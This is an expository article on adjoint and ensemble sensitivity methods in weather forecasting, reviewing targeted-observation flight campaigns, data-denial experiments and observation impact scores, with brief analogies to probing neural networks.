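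| Length of run | Circuits of the system's usual path | Slope from the adjoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | part of one | steady, but too small |
| 0.44 | one | reasonable, with errors of around 100% |
| 2.26 | several | peaks near ±10,000 |
| 131.36 | about 100 | around 10¹⁰⁰ |

The enormous values are correct derivatives. The graph of average z against r is covered in tiny wiggles, because any change in r eventually sends the system along a completely different path. In one of the shorter runs, raising r from 57 to 57.175 lowered the average of z, against the overall trend. In longer runs the wiggles become shallower but much more tightly packed, and their slopes grow exponentially. A change in r of ordinary size spans thousands of wiggles, so its effect follows the trend, while the adjoint gives the slope of the one wiggle at the starting value of r.

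Shortening the run helps only up to a point, because an effect needs time to develop. Lea and colleagues cite a 1986 calculation in which the adjoint of a ten-day atmospheric run gave a warming of 0.12 degrees for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Models that let the ocean respond gave 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. For the Lorenz system, they found a workable compromise by cutting the longest run into segments of about one circuit each, computing the gradient for each segment, and averaging the gradients. This took no more computing than the single long calculation and came within about 10% of the true slope, but they doubted that it would be reliable in more complex systems.

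A later ocean study, *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model*, found the same division. With weak winds the circulation was not chaotic, and the adjoint settled on a stable answer as the runs grew longer. With stronger winds the adjoint diverged, but changing the wind and rerunning the model still worked. But McLay (2006) found that an adjoint kept some useful information even after chaotic eddies had made the system nonlinear. Targeting uses runs of a few days, so its gradients do not reach such extreme values.

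An adjoint may also be the derivative of a simpler model than the one that makes the forecast, because its programmers left some processes out. The tangent linear model behind ECMWF's singular vectors in the late 1990s had no radiation or convection, and its grid was much coarser than that of the ensemble forecasts. Buizza and Montani compared full and linear forecasts and, according to Gilmour and colleagues, attributed most of the difference to linear processes missing from the tangent linear model. Smaller perturbations would not have removed that part of the difference.

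This problem persisted after the 1990s. The adjoint that Qin, Duan and colleagues (2023) used in *Effects of Dropsonde Data in Field Campaigns on Forecasts of Tropical Cyclones* had only simplified versions of the rain, convection and surface-layer schemes. The gradient failed a basic accuracy check on a much finer grid, so they calculated their targets on a 30-kilometre grid.

### A repair that is not the error

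A forecast centre can also use the adjoint once a forecast's error is known. The gradient of that error shows how to change the starting state so that the forecast would have been better. In 1998 Klinker and colleagues at ECMWF defined J as the squared size of the two-day forecast error, moved the starting state in the direction that lowered J, recalculated the gradient, and repeated the step. They stopped after three steps, because more would have amplified noise, and called the resulting change the "key analysis errors". Some of the corrected forecasts improved greatly, and many meteorologists came to believe that the method had found the real errors in the analysis.

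Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson (2004), in *The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations and their interpretation*, tested this belief against observations from December 2001 and January 2002. In one of their cases, the two-day forecast was wrong by up to 12 degrees east of Japan, and the method could correct this with a change of 1.2 degrees over Japan two days earlier. If such changes removed real errors, the corrected forecasts should have matched observations better from the first hours. Instead, they matched observations worse than the original forecasts did for about twelve hours, and better after that. The differences were small, but many of the hourly comparisons used around 100,000 observations. When compared with data from wind-measuring radars in America, the corrected forecasts were worse by a statistically significant amount in each of the first twelve hours.

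Isaksen and colleagues also repeated the calculation with three norms: total energy, the inverse of the background error covariance, and an approximate Hessian. All three corrections improved forecasts for days two to seven by a similar amount. But the energy norm produced small, wave-like patterns, while the others produced broad, smooth ones. In places the corrections had opposite signs, so they cannot all have been the true error.

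The two-site example from the theory shows how this can happen. Suppose the ocean value in the analysis is too low by 2 and the coastal value is right. The sensitivity is 1 in the ocean and 3 at the coast, so J is too low by 2. If changes at the two sites count equally, the smallest repair adds 0.6 at the coast and 0.2 in the ocean. This restores J, but most of the change is at the site that was already right. A norm based on the expected errors gives a better repair, adding 0.12 at the coast and 1.63 in the ocean. Real corrections can also compensate for faults in the forecast model. For example, if a model moves storms too slowly, placing a storm too far forward at the start will improve its position two days later.

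There was some contrary evidence from a case over North America, where Klinker and colleagues had found that their correction moved the analysis closer to observations. However, two months of data outweigh one case. One could also object that a better analysis need not lie closer to imperfect observations. Isaksen and colleagues replied that, if so, ECMWF could improve its forecasts by giving observations less weight relative to the earlier forecast, which the centre had tried without success.

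ECMWF stopped work on a data assimilation method that relied on singular vectors to describe analysis errors. Isaksen and colleagues doubted that adjoint methods could locate an error precisely enough to guide the placement of a few dropsondes, the instrument packages that aircraft release on parachutes. They expected better results from several measurements spread over a larger area around the sensitive spot. The finding also matters for editing neural networks, because a change that corrects the output may be at a site that was working properly.

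### Searching with the full model

Mu, Duan and Wang (2003), in *Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation and its applications*, proposed the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP) as a replacement for the leading singular vector. Let F be the full forecast model and x₀ the starting state. The CNOP is the perturbation u that makes

‖F(x₀ + u) − F(x₀)‖

as large as possible while its own size, ‖u‖, stays within a limit β. The limit is necessary because the answer now depends on size. A singular vector has the same shape whatever its size, since doubling a perturbation in a linear model simply doubles its effect. An earlier nonlinear method had maximised the growth rate without a limit, and the search could find perturbations too large to occur in nature. Forecasters can set β to the typical size of analysis errors.

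Mu and colleagues tried the method on an El Niño model with two variables, the sea surface temperature in the eastern Pacific and the depth of the boundary between warm surface water and the cold water below. For small β, the CNOP and the singular vector were almost the same. As β increased, the CNOP changed direction, whereas the singular vector's direction does not depend on β. With β at 0.2, the search found two CNOPs, (−0.050, 0.194) and (0.030, −0.198), which led to warm and cold conditions respectively. In a linear model, the two CNOPs would have been mirror images. With β at 0.1, the CNOP grew into an El Niño within a year, but a singular vector of the same size did not.

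The search for a CNOP starts from a guessed perturbation. The computer runs the full model from the perturbed state and measures how much the forecast changes. It then runs the adjoint backward along this perturbed forecast to find how to increase the change, adjusts the perturbation, and shrinks it if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats these steps until the result stops improving. Because it uses the full model, the search accounts for growth that depends on the size of the error, but it still needs an adjoint, which may leave out some of the model's physics. It can also stop at a local maximum, where no small adjustment increases the effect but a quite different perturbation would. Wang and Tan (2010) proposed a version that uses an ensemble instead of an adjoint, and in a simple model it found very similar perturbations.

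CNOP requires considerable computation because every round needs a forward and a backward run. In October 2020, forecasters used it to plan observations of the tropical cyclone Nangka. According to Qin and colleagues, the calculation started about 35 hours before the flight and took up to eleven hours. It used a forecast of the conditions at flight time because no analysis for that time existed yet. Li, Duan and colleagues have since applied CNOP to a neural weather model (*Improving tropical cyclone track forecast*, 2025).

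Linear methods can choose better targets than random selection despite their errors, so CNOP has to improve on singular vectors to justify its extra computation. Wang, Mu and Huang (2011), in *Application of conditional non-linear optimal perturbations to tropical cyclone adaptive observation*, compared the two for 36-hour forecasts of the typhoons Matsa and Shanshan. They applied the same size limit to both, based on the expected errors of the earlier forecast. The CNOPs had different patterns from the leading singular vectors and changed the forecast's energy more in the region of interest. The larger energy change was expected, because the CNOP search maximises it in the full model. The effect on the typhoons' tracks is more informative because the search did not optimise for it, and the CNOPs did as well as the singular vectors or better on this measure. However, the model left out moist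 physics, which is important for typhoons, and the experiment added no observations.

Qin and colleagues used real measurements from flights around four tropical cyclones in 2020. For each storm, they ran the forecast without the dropsondes, with all of them, and with only those inside the area CNOP had identified as sensitive. Using all the data improved some forecasts and made others worse. Using only the data from the sensitive areas either gave about the same benefit as the full set or avoided most of the harm. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only four storms, and for one of them, Higos, air traffic restrictions left only one of eight dropsondes inside the area, at its edge.

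Earlier experiments with 7 and 20 past cyclones are somewhat stronger. Qin and colleagues report that CNOP targets improved track forecasts by 13–46%, a larger improvement than targets from the leading singular vector gave. The ensemble transform Kalman filter did about as well as CNOP. Like singular vectors, the filter assumes linear growth, but it estimates current errors from the ensemble, so a better treatment of nonlinearity may not be the only way to improve on singular vectors.

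## Flight campaigns and data-denial experiments

From 1997 onwards, weather services sent aircraft to places chosen by calculation, released dropsondes there, and compared forecasts made with and without the new data. Meteorologists call such a comparison a data-denial experiment. The extra data improved more forecasts than they harmed, but outside the tropics the average gain was small, and in the later campaigns it was hard to detect. The campaigns also lacked an obvious control, because nobody collected the same amount of data at randomly chosen places to see whether it would have helped as much. ECMWF eventually made that comparison by removing existing observations instead of adding new ones.

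### The first campaigns

ECMWF first used singular vectors to choose flight targets in January and February 1997, during the Fronts and Atlantic Storm-Track Experiment (FASTEX). *Forecast skill of the ECMWF model using targeted observations during FASTEX* (Montani, Thorpe and colleagues, 1999) studied five developing storms. The targeted observations reduced forecast errors up to two days ahead by an average of 15% in the region for which ECMWF had calculated the singular vectors, as recounted in *The value of targeted observations Part II* (Buizza, Cardinali and colleagues, 2007). The benefit was less evident elsewhere, as expected if the targeting worked.

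The North Pacific Experiment (NORPEX) followed from 14 January to 27 February 1998. Aircraft released about 700 dropsondes over an ocean with few routine observations. In *The North Pacific Experiment (NORPEX-98)*, Langland and colleagues (1999) describe this lack of observations as a major cause of failed forecasts for winter storms reaching North America. The US Naval Research Laboratory chose some of the targets with singular vectors, and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction chose others with an ensemble method.

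ECMWF later reran ten of the NORPEX cases with and without the dropsondes. According to Cardinali and Buizza's *Forecast skill of targeted observations*, seven of the ten two-day forecasts improved. The average error, measured by total energy, fell by only about 2%, and by 9% in the two best cases.

One reason was that the aircraft had mostly missed the sensitive areas. Cardinali and Buizza added up the energy of the leading singular vectors at the places where dropsondes fell, and divided it by the energy over the whole target region. The result averaged 2.3% and never exceeded 8%. This score understates the coverage somewhat, because data assimilation spreads each correction to neighbouring places. Even so, when the score was higher, the part of the correction along the singular vectors tended to change the forecast more, for better or worse (correlation 0.81).

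On 20 February, 40 dropsondes covered one of the two most sensitive areas, and the correction from their data reduced the error in the 500-hectopascal height by 31%. The part of that correction along the singular vectors would have reduced the error by 22% on its own. On 18 February, 17 dropsondes sampled only the edge of the sensitive area, and the error still fell by 9%. This improvement did not come from finding the fast-growing errors that singular vectors are supposed to identify. The part of the correction along the singular vectors would have raised the error by 3%, while the rest would have lowered it by 12%.

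The 31% gain depends heavily on the choice of metric, since no case gained more than 9% in total energy. For this reason, Cardinali and Buizza warn against comparing their 2% directly with the 15% from FASTEX, which came from height fields at single levels.

Toth and colleagues pooled 70 cases from the campaigns of 1997 to 2000, with targets chosen using the ensemble transform Kalman filter, and found that errors in surface pressure fell in about 65% of them, by about 10% on average. In *Issues in targeted observing*, Langland (2005) reported the same average reduction in error for short-range forecasts across the field programmes, with a maximum of 50% in certain cases. He also noted that in most cases the observations had covered only part of the target.

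### Winter storm flights and the 2003 Atlantic campaign

The US weather agency, NOAA, tried targeted flights in its Winter Storm Reconnaissance programme in 1999 and 2000 and made the programme operational in 2001. In twelve cases from 2000, about 60% of the forecasts improved, and in the improved forecasts the error in surface pressure one to two days ahead fell by 19% on average.

A forecaster first picked a threatening weather system up to a week ahead, marked where it would strike, and gave the case a low, medium or high priority. The ensemble transform Kalman filter then ranked the possible flight tracks. NOAA had to request the flight two days before take-off, so the targets depended on a forecast of the conditions the aircraft would meet.

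In the autumn of 2003, European and North American weather services ran a more ambitious campaign over the Atlantic in preparation for THORPEX, a ten-year international programme to improve forecasts of damaging weather. *An update on THORPEX-related research in data assimilation and observing strategies* (Rabier, Gauthier and colleagues, 2008) reports that the campaign produced 277 dropsonde profiles, 214 extra balloon soundings from land and 65 from ships, and about 23,000 extra measurements from commercial aircraft.

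Several centres then ran forecasts with and without these data. ECMWF counted any change of less than 10% in surface pressure error as neutral, and found that 24% of its cases improved, 10% got worse and 66% were neutral. At the UK Met Office, 24% improved, 16% got worse and 60% were neutral. At Météo-France, nine of 22 cases improved and five got worse by more than 10% near the surface, but in the middle of the atmosphere only three improved and five got worse.

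Some of the Météo-France results fit the theory poorly. The forecasts improved more consistently over large regions than over the smaller ones that the targeting was supposed to help. The largest effect came in a case with no extra observations in the sensitive area. Rabier and colleagues attribute this to the design of the experiment, in which data from earlier flights carried over into later analyses, so nobody could trace a given change to a particular day's measurements.

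The planners also had trouble agreeing on where to measure. Target maps from different singular vector calculations were fairly similar, but they agreed poorly with maps from the Met Office's ensemble method.

### Tropical cyclones

*A Review of Targeted Observations* (Majumdar, 2016) covers the whole period and puts the typical average gain outside the tropics at less than 10%. For tropical cyclones, targeted observations usually improved forecasts of the storm's track.

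US aircraft have flown into hurricanes since 1947 to report the storms' position and strength. According to NOAA's *Targeted Observations Project*, researchers began to fly in the poorly observed regions around them in 1982 to improve computer forecasts. In the summer of 2008, programmes from several countries combined their flights around typhoons in the western North Pacific. One aim, according to *THORPEX research and the science of prediction* (Parsons, Beland and colleagues, 2017), was to find regions where extra observations might slow the growth of errors in track forecasts. An ECMWF summary of the campaign reports that the targeted data improved the track forecasts and were most useful near the cyclones.

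This is good evidence for measuring around a cyclone, but much weaker evidence for calculating where to measure, because forecasters can find a typhoon without an adjoint. According to a presentation published by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the effect on track forecasts is mostly beneficial but varies between models, and it is "not yet determined" whether data from computed sensitive areas are more useful than data from random places around a cyclone. The 2020 flights that Qin and colleagues analysed are relevant to this question but covered only four storms.

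### A controlled test with the ocean's own data

Buizza and colleagues identified four weaknesses in the campaign evidence. Aircraft often sampled only part of the computed target, or missed it. To their knowledge, no study had compared computed targets with random or fixed areas of similar size. The size of the target and the number of observations varied greatly from case to case, which made it hard to estimate the value of a given amount of extra data. Most studies had no more than about 50 cases, and researchers had usually selected them because the weather looked interesting, which could have biased the averages.

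Their own experiment avoided these problems by using observations that already existed. It covered 183 days, 91 in the winter of 2003–04 and 92 in the summer of 2004. Every twelve hours, ECMWF calculated the ten leading singular vectors for growth over two days, with the energy norm and without moist physics. It calculated one set for errors that would end up over North America and another for Europe. The target was the 100 ocean grid points where these vectors had the most energy, in the Pacific for North America and in the Atlantic for Europe. The comparison area was a roughly circular set of 100 points around a random centre in the same ocean.

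ECMWF then ran its full data assimilation and forecasts with different selections of the ocean data, always keeping the observations over land and over the other ocean. The table gives Buizza and colleagues' results as the typical (root-mean-square) error, in metres, of two-day forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height.

| Ocean data used | North America, winter | North America, summer | Europe, winter | Europe, summer |
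|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.49 | 16.57 | 25.98 | 17.96 |
| Random area only | 23.18 | 14.61 | 22.10 | 13.04 |
| Fixed average target only | 21.75 | – | – | – |
| Daily target only | 19.93 | 13.90 | 21.02 | 12.82 |
| All except daily target | 18.06 | 12.20 | 18.40 | 10.62 |
| All except random area | 17.11 | 11.81 | 18.33 | 10.40 |
| All | 16.96 | 11.96 | 17.87 | 10.25 |

In winter, with no other Pacific data, observations in the daily targets cut the error over North America by 27.5%, compared with 15.7% for observations in random areas, a difference significant at the 0.1% level. Using all the Pacific data cut the error by 38.3%, so the daily targets alone achieved 72% of that improvement. The targets contained only about 8% of the Pacific readings from one of the main satellite instruments and about a fifth of those from aircraft.

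A random circle is a fairly weak baseline, since it can fall in a part of the ocean that rarely affects North America. The fixed target is a stronger baseline. Buizza and colleagues made it by averaging the daily targets over the winter, and its data cut the error by 20.9%. So a little under half of the daily targets' advantage over random circles came from observing where the ocean is usually sensitive, and the rest came from recalculating the target every twelve hours. The same comparison would be useful in a neural network, where a probe that always reads the same layer corresponds to the fixed target.

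The same data reduced the error much less when the rest of the ocean was well observed. Removing the daily targets from the full set of winter data raised the error over North America from 16.96 to 18.06 metres, while removing random areas raised it to 17.11. Buizza and colleagues give these increases as 4.0% and 0.5% of the error with no ocean data, so they are comparable with the earlier figures. *The value of targeted observations* (Buizza, 2007) also gives them as 6.5% and 0.9% of the error with all the data.

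Observations in the daily targets were worth 7.56 metres when they were the only Pacific data and 1.10 metres when everything else was present. The formula for the value of an observation implies such a decline, as the repeated ocean readings in the two-site example showed. Here, satellite and aircraft data from elsewhere in the Pacific had already corrected much of the error that the targeted data would have corrected.

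These numbers are weak evidence that targeted data are about seven times as valuable as random data in a well-observed ocean, because the factor of seven comes from dividing by a difference of only 0.15 metres. In summer, removing the random areas changed the error by the same amount in the opposite direction, which suggests that 0.15 metres is within the noise.

The Atlantic results were weaker. In winter, with no other Atlantic data, the daily targets reduced the error over Europe by 19.1%, compared with 14.9% for the random areas, and the difference at two days was significant only at the 10% level. With all the other data present, the values were 2.0% and 1.7%, on the same scale as the 4.0% for the Pacific, and the difference was not significant. In summer, the daily targets alone reduced the error by 28.6%, compared with 27.3% for the random areas.

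Buizza and colleagues suggest that the Atlantic's smaller size is partly responsible, because a random circle there is more likely to overlap the target. The comparison is also slightly flawed, because the Atlantic targets contained about 22% more readings from the satellite instrument than the random areas did, whereas in the Pacific the numbers were almost equal. Some of the targets' slight advantage in the Atlantic may therefore have come from having more data.

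These averages include many days when little was at stake. *The value of targeted observations Part III* (Cardinali, Buizza and colleagues, 2007) found that targeted observations over the Atlantic were most valuable when a tropical cyclone moved north and turned into an ordinary mid-latitude storm. Buizza reports that over eight such days in August 2005, removing the targeted data raised the two-day forecast error over Europe by 12.9%, compared with 2.1% when data were removed from random areas. Over 23 days of this type in September 2005, the figures were only 3.3% and 1.5%. With so few storms, the large effect may be partly due to chance, but it suggests reserving extra observations for particular kinds of weather.

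A forecast improvement of a few per cent is still worth having if it is cheap. ECMWF's two-day forecast error over North America fell by about 36% between 1995 and 2005, or a few per cent a year, so Buizza compares the average gain from targeted data in a well-observed ocean to about a year of general progress in forecasting.

### The 2011 winter flights

NOAA had made its winter programme operational because of the early results, and by 2011 nobody had recently tested it with a modern forecasting system. Hamill, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data on Mid-latitude Numerical Weather*, tested it using the flights of January to March 2011. Aircraft from Alaska, Hawaii, Japan and Mississippi released 776 dropsondes for 98 cases, 22 of them high priority. Hamill and colleagues ran ECMWF's system continuously over the period, once with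 the dropsonde data and once without. Both runs also used the roughly ten million other observations that ECMWF normally assimilates.

For each case, they measured the error in winds, temperature and surface pressure within ten degrees of where the forecaster had expected trouble, at the time the forecaster had named. These times were between twelve hours and five days ahead. About as many forecasts got worse as improved, and the average difference was not significant. The high-priority cases did not appear to do better than the others, although there were too few for a formal test. Errors over North America as a whole and forecasts of rain and snow in the United States did not improve significantly either.

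Hamill and colleagues judged the forecasts against the analysis from the run that included the dropsondes. This should slightly favour that run at short range, so the finding that it was not significantly better is a little stronger than it looks.

### Why the gains became smaller

The denser observing network has the most direct support as an explanation. Between the first flights and 2011, weather centres gained many more satellite and aircraft observations, and the ECMWF experiments show how much the value of targeted data depends on what other data is available. However, those experiments compared a full network with an ocean that had no observations. The network of the late 1990s was between the two, so the experiments do not show how much of the decline the newer observations caused.

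Data assimilation had also improved. In companion experiments that Buizza describes, removing all the ocean data did more harm with the older 3D-Var method than with 4D-Var. 4D-Var is better at carrying information from well-observed regions into empty ones, so it depends less on any particular reading when observations are plentiful. When there are very few, it gets more out of each one than 3D-Var does.

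Hamill and colleagues also considered whether the aircraft had covered too little of the targets. The 2011 flights released only about eight dropsondes per case, and aircraft have limited range. But the flights of the 1990s had the same problem, so poor coverage cannot easily explain why later gains were smaller. The ECMWF experiments also suggest that better coverage would have a limited benefit, since removing every observation from the target raised the average winter error over North America by only 6.5%.

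The targeting method may have contributed too. NOAA's ensemble transform Kalman filter makes different assumptions about errors than the ECMWF system that then used the data. Target maps from different methods disagreed in 2003, so the choice of method can change where an aircraft is sent. Hamill and colleagues thought this was a secondary problem, relying on the general view among researchers because their own experiment tried only one method.

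Part of the decline may not be real. The early averages came from small sets of selected cases and often from a single variable, such as surface pressure. Averaging 12 or 18 cases can easily produce a gain that a longer, less selective record would not. Most likely, the early gains were somewhat overstated, and better networks and data assimilation then reduced them further, but the published experiments cannot separate these effects.

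Parsons and colleagues cite a review for THORPEX which concluded that targeted flights were generally not justified for forecasts of large mid-latitude weather systems, because the improvements were so small. It also confirmed that observations in sensitive areas were more valuable than randomly placed ones. A calculation can rank places correctly even when none of them is worth the cost of a flight, which typically includes tens of thousands of dollars for fuel alone.

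### What removing data cannot show

Buizza and colleagues treat the loss from removing targeted data as an upper limit on what new data could add, because extra observations would join an even richer network and so should be worth less than those already there. This holds only if the new data are similar in kind and quality to the data that ECMWF removed, which Buizza calls a strong assumption. A dropsonde measures wind and temperature down through cloud, where satellites have difficulty observing. It could therefore supply information that was never in the network, and the experiment did not measure the value of such information.

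The experiments also removed data every twelve hours for months at a time. Each analysis therefore started from a forecast already degraded by earlier removals, so the measured loss includes an accumulated effect that a single flight would not have. When ECMWF tested the 2003 data by adding each case's observations separately, the effects were generally smaller than in the continuous runs.

An insignificant average does not prove that the data were worthless. The 98 cases from 2011 varied widely in weather and forecast length, so a modest average gain, or a large gain in a few rare storms, could have gone undetected. Hamill and colleagues mention that another researcher had used an adjoint method to estimate observation impact and found large benefits from the dropsondes in several cases from 2012, but no data-denial experiment had yet confirmed this.

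Researchers suggested targeting satellite observations instead of flights. A geostationary satellite could scan a sensitive region more often, or a forecasting centre could use more of the readings it already receives from that region. The second option is closer to monitoring a neural network, where every activation is already available and the only choice is which ones to use.

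## Records from operational forecasting centres

Weather centres also use the adjoint to judge observations they have already assimilated. *Estimation of observation impact using the NAVDAS adjoint system* (Langland and Baker, 2004) introduced a procedure that estimates how much each observation raised or lowered the error of a one-day forecast. Meteorologists call this estimate observation impact.

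The procedure grew out of flight planning. Baker and Langland (2007) recount in *Diagnostics for Evaluating the Impact of Satellite Observations* that Roger Daley derived the adjoint of data assimilation in 1996, while researchers were preparing for the FASTEX flights. Several centres later adopted the procedure for routine monitoring. NASA GMAO's *GEOS-FP Observation Impact Information* gives observation impact scores for the office's current forecasts.

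### Two forecasts and two gradients

The calculation compares two forecasts for the same moment. One starts from the analysis, a, and the other from b, the short earlier forecast that data assimilation used as its first guess. Because b lacks the latest observations, any difference between the two forecasts comes from those observations.

Let p be the error of the forecast from b a day later, and q the error of the forecast from a. Nobody knows the true state, so the centre measures both errors against its own analysis for that later time. With E as the matrix that weights the different kinds of error, J is pᵀEp without the new observations and qᵀEq with them. The change in J factorises like a difference of two squares:

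qᵀEq − pᵀEp = (q − p)ᵀE(p + q)

The difference q − p is what the correction a − b has grown into, which is approximately M(a − b), where M is the tangent linear model. Data assimilation computes the correction as a − b = Kd. Here d lists the differences between the readings and the values expected from b, and K, the gain, is the matrix of weights that turns those differences into corrections. For a single observation, K is Bh / (hᵀBh + r) in the earlier notation. Substituting gives

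δJ ≈ dᵀKᵀ(MᵀEp + M′ᵀEq)

where M follows the forecast from b and M′ the forecast from a. Each term in the brackets is half the gradient of J for one of the two forecasts. The adjoint model carries the errors back to the starting time, and Kᵀ carries the result back to the observations, which leaves one number per observation. Multiplying that number by the observation's own entry in d gives its impact. A negative impact means that the observation reduced the forecast error. Impacts add up, so a centre can total them by instrument, region or satellite channel. The whole calculation takes about as much computing as repeating the analysis and forecast.

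The two-site example shows why both gradients are necessary. Suppose the first guess is right at the coast and too low by 2 in the ocean. The forecast quantity is three times the coastal value plus the ocean value, so it is also too low by 2, and its squared error is 4. The ocean instrument gives an exact reading, while the coastal one reads 1 too high. The gains are 0.09 at the coast and 0.8 in the ocean, so the coastal reading raises the forecast quantity by 0.27 and the ocean reading raises it by 1.6. This leaves the forecast quantity 0.13 too low and reduces its squared error by 3.98.

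The gradient from the first forecast alone gives a predicted fall of 7.49, nearly double the true value, because the slope of a squared error gets smaller as the error shrinks. The gradient from the second forecast alone gives only 0.48. The average of the two predictions is 3.98, of which the ocean reading contributes 3.40 and the coastal reading 0.58.

In *Recent developments in the use and understanding of adjoint-derived estimates*, Gelaro, Langland and Todling found the same problem in NASA's forecasts for July 2005. A single gradient overstated the benefit of the observations by roughly a factor of two, while estimates that allowed for curvature came within about 15% of the actual benefit. Baker and Langland report that the two-gradient formula recovered about 85% of the true change in the US Navy's system, and that NASA and the Canadian weather service obtained similar figures. They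 attribute the shortfall to nonlinearity and to moist processes missing from the adjoint.

The second gradient depends on the analysis, and therefore on all the observations, so changing one reading changes the score of every other. This effect was small for large groups of observations in NASA's system, but nobody had shown it to be negligible in general.

### Only about half the observations help

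Gelaro and colleagues found that, on average, only 50–54% of observations reduce the 24-hour forecast error. Most of the total reduction came from observations that differed moderately from the first guess and had moderate effects, rather than from a few extreme ones.

Nearly half the observations can score as harmful without nearly half the instruments being faulty. Where the first guess is already good, most of the difference between reading and guess is instrument error, so the score is about as likely to be harmful as beneficial. In the example, the coastal site needed no correction and its reading was wrong, but the score was beneficial because the error happened to push the forecast the right way. Had the reading been 1 too low instead, the score would have been harmful, at +0.73.

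The total effect of many observations can be reliably good even when only a small majority of them help and a single score is almost no evidence of whether that reading was worth taking. If 52% of 100,000 equal and independent contributions are beneficial, they outnumber the harmful ones by 4,000, whereas chance would typically produce a difference of about 300. Real contributions are neither equal nor independent, so the calculation is only an illustration.

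Scores averaged over weeks are more informative. Baker and Langland report that in early 2006 the US Navy noticed that wind estimates from one satellite were consistently raising forecast errors in the Southern Hemisphere. A data-denial experiment confirmed that dropping the estimates furthest from the point beneath the satellite improved five-day forecasts by the equivalent of about three hours. The fault was in the processing, which did not give each scan line its own time stamp. The scores also helped the Navy find wrong station heights in its records and a balloon station in Hawaii whose wind directions were off by about 30 degrees.

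In January 2007, satellite microwave measurements, satellite wind estimates, weather balloons and commercial aircraft had the largest impacts in both the NASA and Navy systems. In both systems, data from one microwave channel over parts of India and central Canada made forecasts worse. Gelaro and colleagues suggest that land or ice could have contaminated the signal.

### Why impact scores and data denial disagree

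An observation's share of the improvement can differ from how much the error would grow without it. Suppose two instruments take equally accurate readings at the ocean site. Together they reduce the expected squared error by 3.56, so by symmetry each has an average score of 1.78. Removing one would raise the error by only 0.36, because the other supplies most of the same information.

Gelaro and Zhu (2009), in *Examination of observation impacts derived from observing system experiments*, compared two ways of measuring the impact of observations in NASA's system in July 2005 and January 2006. They calculated impact scores with all the data present, then removed eight sets of observations, one at a time. Outside the tropics, the two methods agreed fairly well on the importance of most observing systems. In the tropics they ranked the systems similarly, but the losses from removing data were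 much larger, and removing any one of several systems raised the error measure by more than half. Impact scores cannot assign more than half of the total to each of several systems, because the shares must add up to 100%.

Other instruments partly compensated for those that were removed. When Gelaro and Zhu removed the microwave sounders on three satellites, the share of the infrared sounder AIRS rose from just over 10% to almost 20%. Removing the weather balloons raised the share of aircraft data from 13% to 22%. But some observations depended on others. In the tropics in July, AIRS slightly harmed forecasts once the satellite winds were removed, possibly because data assimilation was inferring winds from AIRS data by a rule that works poorly near the equator.

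An impact score measures only what a reading adds to a first guess that already contains earlier readings of the same kind, whereas continuous data denial also degrades the first guess. Gelaro and Zhu repeated three experiments with the original first guess restored, and found that between two-thirds and four-fifths of the loss had come from losing this accumulated information. Restoring it brought the two methods closer for the satellite winds but further apart for the balloons and microwave sounders, so the lost information does not fully explain why the methods disagree.

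Hamill and colleagues reported a null result for dropsondes in 2011 but noted that an adjoint method had credited them with large benefits in 2012. These findings don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and because an adjoint method could give dropsondes good scores even when the forecasts would have been nearly as accurate without them.

### The 2016 North Atlantic campaign

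Researchers used both methods to assess flights made over the North Atlantic in autumn 2016 during the North Atlantic Waveguide and Downstream Impact Experiment (NAWDEX). The NAWDEX scientists used their own judgement, rather than a targeting calculation, to find cloudy regions where condensation was releasing heat, which they expected to cause forecast errors. US aircraft were observing tropical storms further south and west at the same time.

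Schindler, Weissmann and colleagues, in *The Impact of Dropsonde and Extra Radiosonde Observations during NAWDEX*, ran ECMWF's system for a month with and without 724 dropsondes and 471 extra balloon soundings. The extra data reduced forecast errors over the North Atlantic and Europe by 1–3% on average. Some two-day forecasts improved by up to 30%, most clearly after flights around Tropical Storm Karl, which later merged with a mid-latitude storm. The largest deterioration in any single forecast was 20%. Another large improvement came downstream of Hurricane Nicole, although no dropsondes had fallen near it. That improvement may have come from balloons launched in Canada or from the accumulated effect of earlier data.

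An observation from a dropsonde near a tropical storm had about twice the impact score of one from the mid-latitude flights. The extra Canadian balloons, launched from fixed stations in a region with few observations, scored nearly as high per observation as the mid-latitude dropsondes, and four to five times as high as extra balloons in Europe.

ECMWF had meanwhile begun giving less weight to dropsonde readings that differ strongly from the first guess, instead of rejecting them. This matters for targeting because a rejected reading cannot improve the forecast, however well its location was chosen. Schindler and colleagues found that, with the new treatment, wind readings near tropical cyclones had five to seven times the impact they had in the older system, though other changes to the model may have contributed.

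### How planners choose flights now

The main targeting programme outside the tropics is now Atmospheric River Reconnaissance. Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the rain to the western United States and cause most of its flood damage. Ralph, Cannon and colleagues (2020) explain in *West Coast Forecast Challenges and Development of Atmospheric River Reconnaissance* that a forecast one day ahead can misplace an atmospheric river's landfall by more than 200 kilometres, while many of the river basins at risk of flooding are less than 100 kilometres across. The Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E) in California began the programme's flights in 2016, in partnership with the US weather service.

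From 2018, planners used a US Navy adjoint that includes moist processes to calculate the sensitivity of J, the rainfall over part of the West Coast. Rainfall was usually most sensitive to water vapour along the edges of the atmospheric river, where the air was not quite saturated. In 2019 they added ensemble sensitivity, which usually identified the same features, and combined both methods with their own knowledge of fronts and the jet stream. In 2020 they began to sample the same river on consecutive days whenever they could, because early results suggested this helped more than a single flight.

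*Using ECMWF ensemble forecasts for operational observation targeting* (Torn, 2022) describes the ensemble calculation, which uses ECMWF's existing forecasts and can run on a desktop computer. For rainfall, the metric is how strongly each forecast shows the main pattern of disagreement across the ensemble. Before a January 2021 flood in California, that pattern was a north-south shift of the rain along the coast, which accounted for 54% of the variance. One aircraft covered its sensitive area well, but another, coming from Hawaii, could reach only the southern end of a second area.

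The US National Hurricane Center has used the same method since 2019 to plan flights by NOAA's Gulfstream jet. By the end of 2021, it had done so for 58 missions around 16 tropical cyclones. The metric is the storm's later position, measured along the direction in which the ensemble's forecast positions vary most. Planners must submit a route at least 24 hours before take-off, so they calculate the sensitivity from a forecast of conditions 36 or 48 hours ahead. Each flight releases about 30 dropsondes and circles the storm at least once, whatever the sensitivity map shows. For Hurricane Ida in August 2021, the jet circled the storm twice and sampled a sensitive area to the north-east.

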